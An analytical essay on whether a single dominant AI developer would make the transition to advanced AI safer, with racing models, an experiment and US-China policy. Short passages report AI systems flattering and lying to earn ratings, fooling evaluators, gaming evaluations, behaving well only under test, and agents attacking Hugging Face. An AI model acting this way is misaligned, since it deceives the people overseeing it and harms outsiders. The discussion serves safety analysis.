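# The case for a single AI leader: which parts depend on who leads

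## The case for a single AI leader and how to test whether a claim depends on who leads

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do most intellectual work better than people can, and the American and Chinese governments are strongly interested. Some writers on AI policy think the world would get through the transition to such systems more safely with a single leader, meaning one developer (a company, a state project or a joint project) so far ahead in AI that no rival could catch up soon. Its lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

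A lead of a few months may matter more in AI than in cars or aircraft. Holden Karnofsky suggests in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI might pack hundreds of years of scientific progress into a few months. A developer a few months ahead would then hold technology in effect centuries ahead of everyone else's. This is conjecture, but enough people take it seriously to influence policy recommendations. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

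The number of developers is separate from the number of AI systems. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or many will shape the future, and they tentatively prefer many. They reason that if each AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values, a large population will contain some allies for humanity, while a single AI has only a ten percent chance of being an ally. But one developer could build many AIs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that a single developer would even be better placed than several to keep its AIs evenly matched, though AIs from the same developer may also share the same flaw.

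### Basic terms

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Developers train these systems largely by trial and error, and a developer who is wrong about something will reward the AI for a wrong answer. A firm that trains an AI sales assistant on customer ratings may end up with one that flatters and lies, because doing so earned good ratings.

Misuse means people outside the leading project deliberately using AI to do serious harm. For example, someone with a little training in biology might get a chatbot to walk them through making a contagious virus.

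Power abuse means the leader, or whoever controls it, using AI to gain or keep power illegitimately. For example, a chief executive could sell AI to the army and the ministries after secretly training it to obey him in a constitutional crisis.

Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than one otherwise would, because a rival may get there first. For example, a laboratory that planned three months of tests might cut them to four weeks after hearing that a competitor will launch in five. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast on AI is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

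Slack is the time and resources a developer can spend on safety without losing its position. If the laboratory is a year ahead of its nearest rival, it can run its three months of tests twice and still launch six months ahead. It can also spend that time on something other than safety.

### Five claims

People who favour a single leader usually offer several arguments at once. Pulled apart, they come to five claims.

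1. Fewer rivals mean more slack. Suppose that designing, installing and testing the controls on an AI takes six months after the rest of the system works. In a close race, Bostrom argues, a team that takes the six months may simply hand first place to a less careful team, whereas a team far enough ahead can afford them. Formal models of AI races work out how far this holds.
2. Fewer developers mean fewer chances of a dangerous launch. Bostrom expects a large enough pool of developers near the frontier to contain at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards.
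3. A leader can stop unsafe projects. It might buy them, lobby for a ban or sabotage them. Bostrom has in mind a frontrunner that uses its lead to bring about enough global coordination to keep more efficient but less desirable AI from ever launching.
4. A leader can keep dangerous tools from outsiders. If one developer holds the only AI that can help design a virus, it can refuse the request and guard the system against thieves. Hadshar and Davidson, who in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) come down tentatively against merging the Western projects, grant that a merged project would have fewer security systems to protect and probably more money for protecting them. They add that it might also attract more serious attacks.
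5. A good leader will use its power well. It will share the gains, leave elections alone and let others check what it does.

Only the claim about good use refers to anyone's character. The other four are about how many developers there are and how far ahead one of them is, so they can seem to hold whoever leads. I think much of the case's appeal comes from that impression.

A developer that can stop unsafe projects can also stop safe ones, including whichever rival is most likely to expose the developer's wrongdoing. The conclusion that this ability makes the world safer therefore also depends on an assumption about what the leader wants.

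### Where the case came from

The idea of one dominant power is older than the current AI industry. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. The idea attracted Bostrom because any singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers fail to solve, such as dangerous arms races. He also warned that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run state may lose people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours or face invasion, and its citizens can see better societies elsewhere. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no other society outside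 it.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the idea to AI projects. It asks whether the frontrunner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, and whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. A single leader, as defined above, is less than a singleton. It has no close rival, but it does not yet rule anyone and may never try to. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine account of Bostrom's argument, reports his view that many of the factors that keep human powers from exploiting such an advantage would not restrain an artificial system.

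Without a clear leader, several projects close to success may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning, according to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the book's section on collaboration. Bostrom's remedy there was for projects to collaborate, not for one developer to outrun the rest. He also proposed a principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose objections appear in the same summary, thought the race model was probably too simple to fit reality. Firms may invest in safety out of self-interest, for instance because customers reward it.

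By 2017 Bostrom had distinguished two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people empowered by such AI to use it for the common good. In his account, close competition makes the control problem harder but also makes one small group less likely to take control of the future. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagreed with the single-leader camp, arguing in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

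### Caution and competition

Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, draws a similar distinction between a "caution" frame and a "competition" frame. Someone in the caution frame worries about how the transition to advanced AI happens. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome, followed by a scramble in which rival powers, already armed with very advanced technology, expand or fight as fast as they can. The remedies are slowing down and building trust between governments. Someone in the competition frame worries about who makes the decisions when AI arrives, such as whether it is an authoritarian regime or a democracy, or a wise company or a foolish one, and may well want to speed up a favoured country or company.

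The two frames weigh the leader's identity so differently because they rest on different guesses about alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails, the AI does not carry out its makers' wishes, so it matters little whether those wishes were kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue an extreme version of this in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." If alignment is easy, the AI does what the leader wants, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the leader's goals.

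Nobody has settled how hard alignment is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures will drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent, with answers spread throughout.

Even on the most pessimistic view, though, who leads still matters somewhat, because the leader decides whether to use the slack for safety, and a careless leader may not. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore this only because they think even careful developers have almost no chance of success.

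Karnofsky takes both frames seriously, but he fears that people overrate competition. He thinks people find beating the bad guys more exciting than avoiding a disaster that has no villain, and are too sure which side is good. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* similarly argues that American advocates of racing either assume that American values are superior or do not care what is good for other countries.

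The case for a single leader draws on both frames. Karnofsky notes that a cautious person might want to move fast now so that one country gets a clear enough lead to take its time later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, openly combines the two frames in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He warns that authoritarian states could use superintelligence for conquest and that every month of lead will matter for safety. The safety argument might still hold under a different leader, but the conquest argument would not, because it is about which leader to fear.

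### Four leaders and three questions

One way to separate the two kinds of claim is to hold the lead fixed and change the leader. Four types are enough to cover the main possibilities:

- A trustworthy leader protects people it has no stake in, keeps its power within agreed limits and accepts being checked.
- A self-interested leader is well informed but counts only its own gains and losses.
- A reckless leader underrates the danger or does not care about it.
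- A malevolent leader wants to dominate or hurt others, and may be patient and well informed about how to do it.

These are pure types, and real organisations mix them. The relevant type is that of the controller, meaning whoever can in practice decide what the leading project trains, releases and refuses. The controller may be a founder, a board or a government, and may change.

Each claim raises three questions for each type of leader. Can this leader do what the claim requires? Will it? Is the result good for everyone else? Because the lead is the same for all four types, the answer to the first question tends to be the same too, and the types differ on the second. The third question matters because a leader may do exactly what the claim predicts and still leave outsiders worse off.

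"Good" here means better than if the same developer had close rivals. Without that baseline, the test could be biased for or against the case for a single leader. For example, a reckless developer is dangerous with or without rivals, so its danger counts against the case only if having a lead fails to make it any safer.

The test leaves out how likely each type of developer is to take the lead. That omission matters because a developer may get ahead by skipping safety work. But likelihood is a separate question, and including it would make it impossible to tell whether a claim failed because of the leader's character or because of the odds of getting such a leader.

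### The test on a town's water company

In a hypothetical town, one company owns the reservoir, the treatment works and all the pipes, and a competitor would need ten years to lay a second network. The baseline is the same town with two companies, each with its own pipes, so households can switch.

Someone claims that the sole company will supply cleaner water, because it need not skimp on treatment to undercut a competitor's price. Any of the four owners can do this, since they have the money and nobody can take their customers. A trustworthy owner does it everywhere, including in the poor district at the end of the line, whose complaints could never hurt her. A self-interested owner prevents the outbreak that would bring lawsuits or reach his own home, but does nothing about the metal slowly dissolving from old pipes in a district where he knows nobody and the customers have no other supplier.

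A reckless owner thinks the engineers exaggerate and spends the treatment budget on a new headquarters. If the town had a second company, households could at least switch to it. A malevolent owner may keep the water clean but shut the valves on any street that votes against her brother for mayor. She does what the claim requires, but the town would still be better off with two companies. So the claim holds for the trustworthy owner, holds in part for the self-interested one, and fails for the other two.

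Another claim is that one company means fewer trenches in the streets, because nobody lays a second set of pipes. This benefit comes from the absence of a competitor, so the owner doesn't have to do or want anything for the town to get it. A malevolent owner might dig up a street out of spite, but she could also do that if she had a competitor. The claim therefore holds for all four owners. But the benefit is small, and a town could accept the claim in full and still refuse to let the malevolent owner run its only water company.

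## How fewer rivals give a leader time for safety work

The first of the five claims is that an AI developer has more time for safety work when it has fewer rivals. In the earlier example, a laboratory cuts its tests short because a competitor is about to launch. Each extra week of tests makes a disaster less likely, but during that week the laboratory may lose customers to the competitor. If the competitor has skipped its own tests, waiting does not remove the danger, because the competitor can cause the disaster instead. Without the competitor, no one else can launch first or cause the disaster, so the only drawback of testing is the delay.

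This can happen even if all the managers at the laboratory and its competitor want to run their tests.

### Racing for first place

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) first stated the argument formally in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than precautions do. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

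A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The three authors thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A team considers cutting its precautions by a tiny amount ε:

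- Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team values a success by e more when the success is its own.
- If the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

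Every team takes full precautions if μ is at least as large as enmity (e) times the number of teams (n). With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, each takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still face a 60 percent chance of disaster.

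Armstrong and colleagues write about several teams, but their payoffs also imply what a lone team would do. A lone team always wins, so its payoff is s, and it chooses s = 1, the maximum level of safety. This holds however hostile the team is, because enmity matters only when another team might win.

The result changes when every team can see every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best, and let s be the leader's level of precautions. The second team can overtake only if its precautions are more than Δ below s. Overtaking therefore gives it at most s − Δ, while conceding gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It concedes as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader takes precautions of Δ/e, or full precautions if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent if the enmity is 1 and 40 percent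 if it is 0.5.

The slack claim can be written as a fraction, in which the leader's safety grows in proportion to its lead and shrinks as the follower's hostility grows. The follower's hostility matters in this step because the leader has to stay careless enough that a hostile follower sees no point in taking more risk to catch up.

On average, it does not help if the teams know where they stand. With two bitter rivals and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows anything and two thirds if both know everything. A team with no information takes precautions of 0.5 whatever its position. An informed leader takes more only if its lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in one race out of four. In the other three, the leader learns that its rival is close and takes fewer precautions.

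Having fewer teams usually makes the race safer, but Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Adding teams then reduces the danger, because only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

In this very simple model, each team makes a single choice and safety is measured in abstract units. Nobody is impatient, so a lone team has no reason to hurry. The model shows the direction of the effect, but not how many months of safety work are lost when a rival is added.

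### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the time between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan calls the takeoff period. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, and the lab chooses the share for capability research.

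If that share is 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Cutting the share to 25 percent extends the period only to 22.1 months, partly because the lab keeps adding chips, doubling its total computing power every six months. Research also has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace.

The danger in the model is a loss of control over a misaligned AI, or a similar catastrophe. Gan measures it as a hazard, the monthly rate at which the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Some of the hazard comes from using a powerful model and builds up every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties and builds up with each step forward. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

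A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at each level. Gan combines these two effects into the "value of a month", which is how much the total hazard falls if the takeoff takes one month longer. For example, a value of 8.3 percent means that the total hazard falls by 0.083, which would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

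Extra time helps only if people can use it to learn how to make the next system safer. If they learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add months of exposure to risk, and in Gan's calibration no lab would want to slow down, with or without rivals.

If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this for every lab. Labs have a reason to hurry because arriving early makes them more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

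Now suppose that one of N equal labs considers doing enough extra research to arrive a month earlier.

1. The cost is V/N, where V is the value of a month. The lab's own work accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so speeding up adds only one Nth of V.
2. Arriving earlier brings the payoff forward, which is worth r, the lab's monthly discount rate. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent.
3. Arriving earlier also improves the lab's odds of the prize, which is worth κ(N−1)π/N. Here κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win.

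The lab speeds up until the cost equals the gains, so V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side, which Gan calls the racing hurdle, is the amount of hazard a month of delay must remove before a racing lab will accept the delay. If the hurdle is 5 percent, a lab won't wait a month to remove only 4 percent.

### The hurdle for four labs, three, two and one

Gan sets the prize at three times the value of one lab's business, so π is 3/(3 + N), or 3/7 with four labs. The first part of the hurdle is then 4 × 0.25 = 1 percent and the second is 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 9.6 percent, for a total of 10.6 percent a month. The other rows use the same calculation.

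| Labs | Nr (% a month) | κ(N−1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 1 (extension) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The last row extends the model, which Gan states for two or more labs. With N = 1, there is no rival to take the prize from, so the contest term is zero. The lab also counts all the hazard it creates, so Nr shrinks to r. The remaining hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, low enough that the lab accepts almost any delay that makes it safer.

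The remaining figures in that row come from a case that Gan does work out, in which all the labs follow a common rule that sets the same research share for each to maximise their joint payoff. Three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. A lone lab faces the same calculation as the rule-maker, because both count the whole hazard and neither can win a prize at someone else's expense.

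Gan says these inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chooses κ so that the model reproduces that share, so the model is not evidence that labs race this hard. It does imply that if labs race this fast despite this much danger, impatience and shared hazard cannot fully explain it, because together they produce a hurdle of only 0.75 percent. The contest for the prize must account for the rest.

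The effect is much smaller if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 points compared with 69 in the 75 percent case. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but Gan's method stops working below about 11.8 percent, because labs would exceed the assumed research share even with no prize to win. The direction of the effect seems to stay the same. At a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the value of a month at the assumed speed is still 0.31 percent, a little above a lone lab's hurdle of 0.25, so a lone lab would still slow down somewhat.

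Most of the improvement in the table comes from removing the last rival. Going from four labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 81 to 53 percent, and going from two to one lowers it to 6. The pattern is even stronger if, as Gan also considers, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard however many labs there are. The hurdles for four, three, two and one labs are then about 8.0, 8.3, 7.5 and 0.75 percent. Merging four labs into three would leave them racing slightly harder, although Gan finds that the total risk still falls because there are fewer sources of it.

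So the model supports having no close rival far more strongly than it supports having fewer rivals. That helps the case for a single leader, but the case then depends on the one row that Gan did not write the model for.

### Why the leader's character does not matter here

Neither model includes malicious developers. Gan's labs are identical, all know how large the hazard is, and would each lose everything in a catastrophe. They race because each counts only part of the danger it adds but keeps all of the advantage of arriving early.

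Making one lab more careful helps only a little. Gan supposes that one of the three labs adopts the very low research share that the common rule would set, whatever the others do. Its rivals cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A lab cannot give itself time for safety work just by being careful, because its rivals still want to win.

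If the rivals disappear, the contest term κ(N−1)π becomes zero for selfish and generous labs alike. Gan finds that it would also vanish if every lab published its findings at once, since no lab could then get ahead. In both cases the pressure goes away because the payoffs change, even if the labs' motives stay the same.

For a lone lab, only r remains, and it depends on who the leader is, as does the lab's own estimate of the hazard. An impatient leader has a high r, and a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary sees no value in a month of delay. Having no rivals removes one reason to hurry but leaves the leader's own reasons in place. What suits the leader also differs from what suits everyone else. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' payoffs and leaves out customers and anyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe.

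### Leaders that can see who is behind them

In both of these models, labs choose how careful to be only once, but real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

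This leads to two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms race all the time. In the other, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind races to catch up while the firm ahead pauses. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would do better by racing. If it is high, they cannot sustain constant racing, because at least one firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. In between, either pattern can take hold.

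One of their examples lies in this middle range. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold and the follower is slightly behind. If the follower will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader does best by advancing at the speed of safety and letting the follower catch up. If the follower will race no matter what, the leader races immediately, because that earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the follower catches up. The leader's character, its lead and the danger are the same in both cases, so its choice differs only because it expects the rival to act differently.

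A leader that intends to pause may still go past the safe level first, because pausing lets the follower close the gap. If the danger starts near zero at that threshold and grows with every step beyond it, the first steps raise the leader's profits and preserve its lead at little extra risk. So Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may race some distance above the threshold and stop only when the growing danger outweighs the profit. If the danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, the leader either pauses immediately or never does. And if safety is very far behind, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting.

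This slightly weakens the claim that a leader has slack for safety work. A leader may use part of its lead to build more capability, even when it knows the danger and plans to be careful eventually. Pausing also uses up its lead, so the slack runs out.

### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that people respond to incentives in a calculating way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 online participants behaved. Participants were paired, and each played a company competing with the other's to develop a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5 steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five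 chance of being the last.

The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units of the experiment's currency. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the task. The more often it had chosen the unsafe option, the more likely a setback was. For a winner that had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on which group the pair was in.

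The researchers predicted that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who like risk would choose the unsafe option more often, but found no significant link. Both results fit the idea that being in a race affects people's choices more than their temperament does, although failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

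In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, participants were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, for a participant who had just played safe in a level race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. Being ahead made people more careful. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The effect of being ahead is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice.

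The caution that comes with being ahead seems to disappear for participants who had just played unsafe themselves. The coefficients, −0.296 for the lead and +0.466 for a lead held by someone who had just played unsafe, add up to a small positive number. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later. So temperament may matter, and a lead may mostly increase caution among people who were already careful.

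The experiment cannot settle the question of a single leader. Every participant had a rival, a setback hurt only the player who had it, and online players competing for small sums are very different from a company spending billions. It does add to the models some evidence that real people take more risks when they are losing. That matters for a leader too, because a larger lead puts the follower further behind and so makes it more likely to take risks.

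### What kind of lead gives slack

A lead has to be long compared with the time that safety work takes. As a rough guide to scale, Gan finds that if the common rule could delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best possible result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that spends a full one-year lead on caution is in a loosely similar position, although this comparison ignores any danger from the followers. On these inputs, the year helps a great deal but leaves the risk far above 6 percent.

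A lead also has to be secure, because if a rival steals the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), a one-year lead may shrink to a few weeks. In the Forethought note on merging the Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson point out that better security in effect lengthens the American lead over China, since theft is less likely to shorten it.

Finally, the leader has to know that it is ahead. A laboratory with a two-year lead gains no time for safety work if its managers believe a competitor is two months behind. Leads are hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability as they can count planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise and often wrong.

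Fudenberg and Koh show how secrecy can undermine two firms' efforts to go slowly together. If each firm's progress stays hidden from the other for six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, the firms keep going slowly only if the hidden period is short enough. If the danger is very high, they keep going slowly however long progress stays hidden.

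A large lead gives a leader time for safety work only if the leader knows the lead is large. The same information would make a close race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that its lead is small has reason to hurry. This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safer, since their result is an average over all races, and most of those are close.

### The United States and China

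The competition between the United States and China shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Hadshar and Davidson argue that the further ahead the United States is, the less reason it has to race. Speeding up now could therefore let it go more slowly later, as Karnofsky's cautious person hopes. Merging the Western projects looks like a good way to speed up, since the merged project could use all of their chips.

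But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it might do so faster and more efficiently. Suppose the American projects are nine months ahead, and pooling their chips would add six months to the lead. If China's response then cut the lead by eight months, the lead would be seven months, two months shorter than before the merger. The Forethought note lists other ways the plan could fail. A merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

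Politics could also keep a leader from using its extra time for safety work. If a government creates a merged project to beat China, its leaders will find it hard to justify stopping for six months while the project is winning. The merger would lengthen the lead but might still make it less likely that anyone uses that lead for safety.

Racing between Western companies may be less harmful than the models suggest. Brundage's point that customers may reward safety applies if they can tell which products are safe. Hadshar and Davidson add that competitors check each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could restrain the companies without merging them, and a merged project might still contain rival teams that race each other.

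If three Western labs and one Chinese lab were about equally advanced, merging the Western three would leave two labs in the world. Gan's hurdle would then fall from 10.6 to 5.0 percent a month, rather than to the 0.25 percent it would reach with a single lab, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 81 to 53 percent. That is a real gain on these illustrative numbers, but most of the promised benefit depends on the Chinese project dropping out of contention. The calculation also assumes that the merger doesn't change the Chinese lab's resources or ambitions.

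In the Forethought note, however, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that a merger would probably intensify the race with China and would not significantly lower the risk of AI taking control. They admit that they could be wrong, for instance if China cannot get enough good chips to compete, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead.

The case for seeking a lead depends heavily on whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues argue that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they advise the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, a crash programme to secure a lead could turn China into a close rival, leaving the United States less time for safety work than if it had not tried to get further ahead.

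## Whether self-interest makes any leader avoid misaligned AI

A leader with plenty of time still has to want to spend it on safety. Many people expect even a selfish leader to want this, because a misaligned AI would endanger its maker too.

### The argument from self-interest

The developer of a misaligned superintelligence would be harmed by it too, unlike a factory owner who pollutes a river but lives upstream. Taking power away from people would help an AI pursue a large range of misaligned goals, according to *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, so a capable AI with almost any such goal would try to do it. Its developers would lose their power along with everyone else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that a hasty winner of the AI race is as exposed to a loss of control as anyone, so on average winning may leave even the victor worse off.

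Smaller failures also harm the maker. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who expects developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American reactor accident of 1979, because the public and regulators would turn against them. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power to tasks the owner did not authorise, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The owner loses income on all the computing power the agents divert.

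Self-interest gives a leader more reason to avoid misaligned AI when it has no rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies races in which a catastrophe hurts every player equally. If a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system, a developer faces the same danger whether or not it holds back, so only the prize for winning affects its decision. Without rivals, holding back removes the danger, so even a selfish leader has a reason to do it.

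The argument from self-interest holds only if the leader believes misaligned AI is dangerous, can tell an aligned AI from one that only looks aligned, would suffer if things went wrong, and would gain little from hurrying.

### Does the leader believe in the danger?

Self-interest does not make a reckless leader, who by definition disregards such risks, avoid misaligned AI. A malevolent leader may still avoid it, since someone who wants to dominate other people can understand that an AI might dominate him.

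Several heads of AI companies say they take the danger seriously. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

Their companies' conduct is less reassuring. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the firms' approach to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there". One of its examples is OpenAI disbanding its "superalignment" team, its only team for keeping future superhuman AI under control. But all of these companies have close rivals, so their conduct is weak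 evidence about what any of them would do if it had none.

A leader can also believe in the danger but underestimate it. One who puts the risk at 1 percent when it is really 20 percent will do far too little about it. Rendall and colleagues expect that even people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe.

### Can the leader tell real alignment from apparent alignment?

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people evaluating it into thinking it was grasping the object. It was in the developers' interest to have a robot that could grasp things, but that did not help them because they thought this one could.

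A more capable system might deliberately fool its makers by behaving well during training so that they deploy it. Guest and colleagues called this possibility hypothetical in 2023. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's research, that current systems are beginning to show the awareness of their situation that such deception would require.

A leader may also align its current systems and wrongly assume that the same methods will work on later ones. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that was blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have made it behave better with existing techniques. They suggest that the failure may have been good for the world, because a well-behaved Sydney could have given people false confidence in techniques that might not work on stronger systems.

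Passing tests gives a leader only limited evidence that a system is safe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models a leader who keeps testing a system before launch. In the model, a system with probability r of causing a catastrophe also fails each test with probability r. If a leader initially thinks r is equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, one passed test raises the probability that it is 10 percent from 50 to 53 percent. Ten passes in a row raise it to 76 percent, which still leaves about a one in four chance that the risk is 20 percent, twice as high. Even this is optimistic, because a misaligned system that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over will pass as often as an aligned one.

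Having no rivals doesn't help a leader notice that its AI is misaligned, and may make it harder. Competitors have a motive to find each other's mistakes, as Hadshar and Davidson noted in defence of keeping several projects. A self-interested leader could hire outside auditors instead, but it would have to want bad news about a system it has already paid for.

### Does the leader bear the loss?

A misaligned AI that kills everyone would kill the leader too, so even a selfish leader has a reason to avoid that outcome. But Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and the survivors might include the leader.

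Many lesser harms fall on people other than the leader. Developers have little incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychologically and socially. Misaligned systems can hurt outsiders too. Pinter mentions the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

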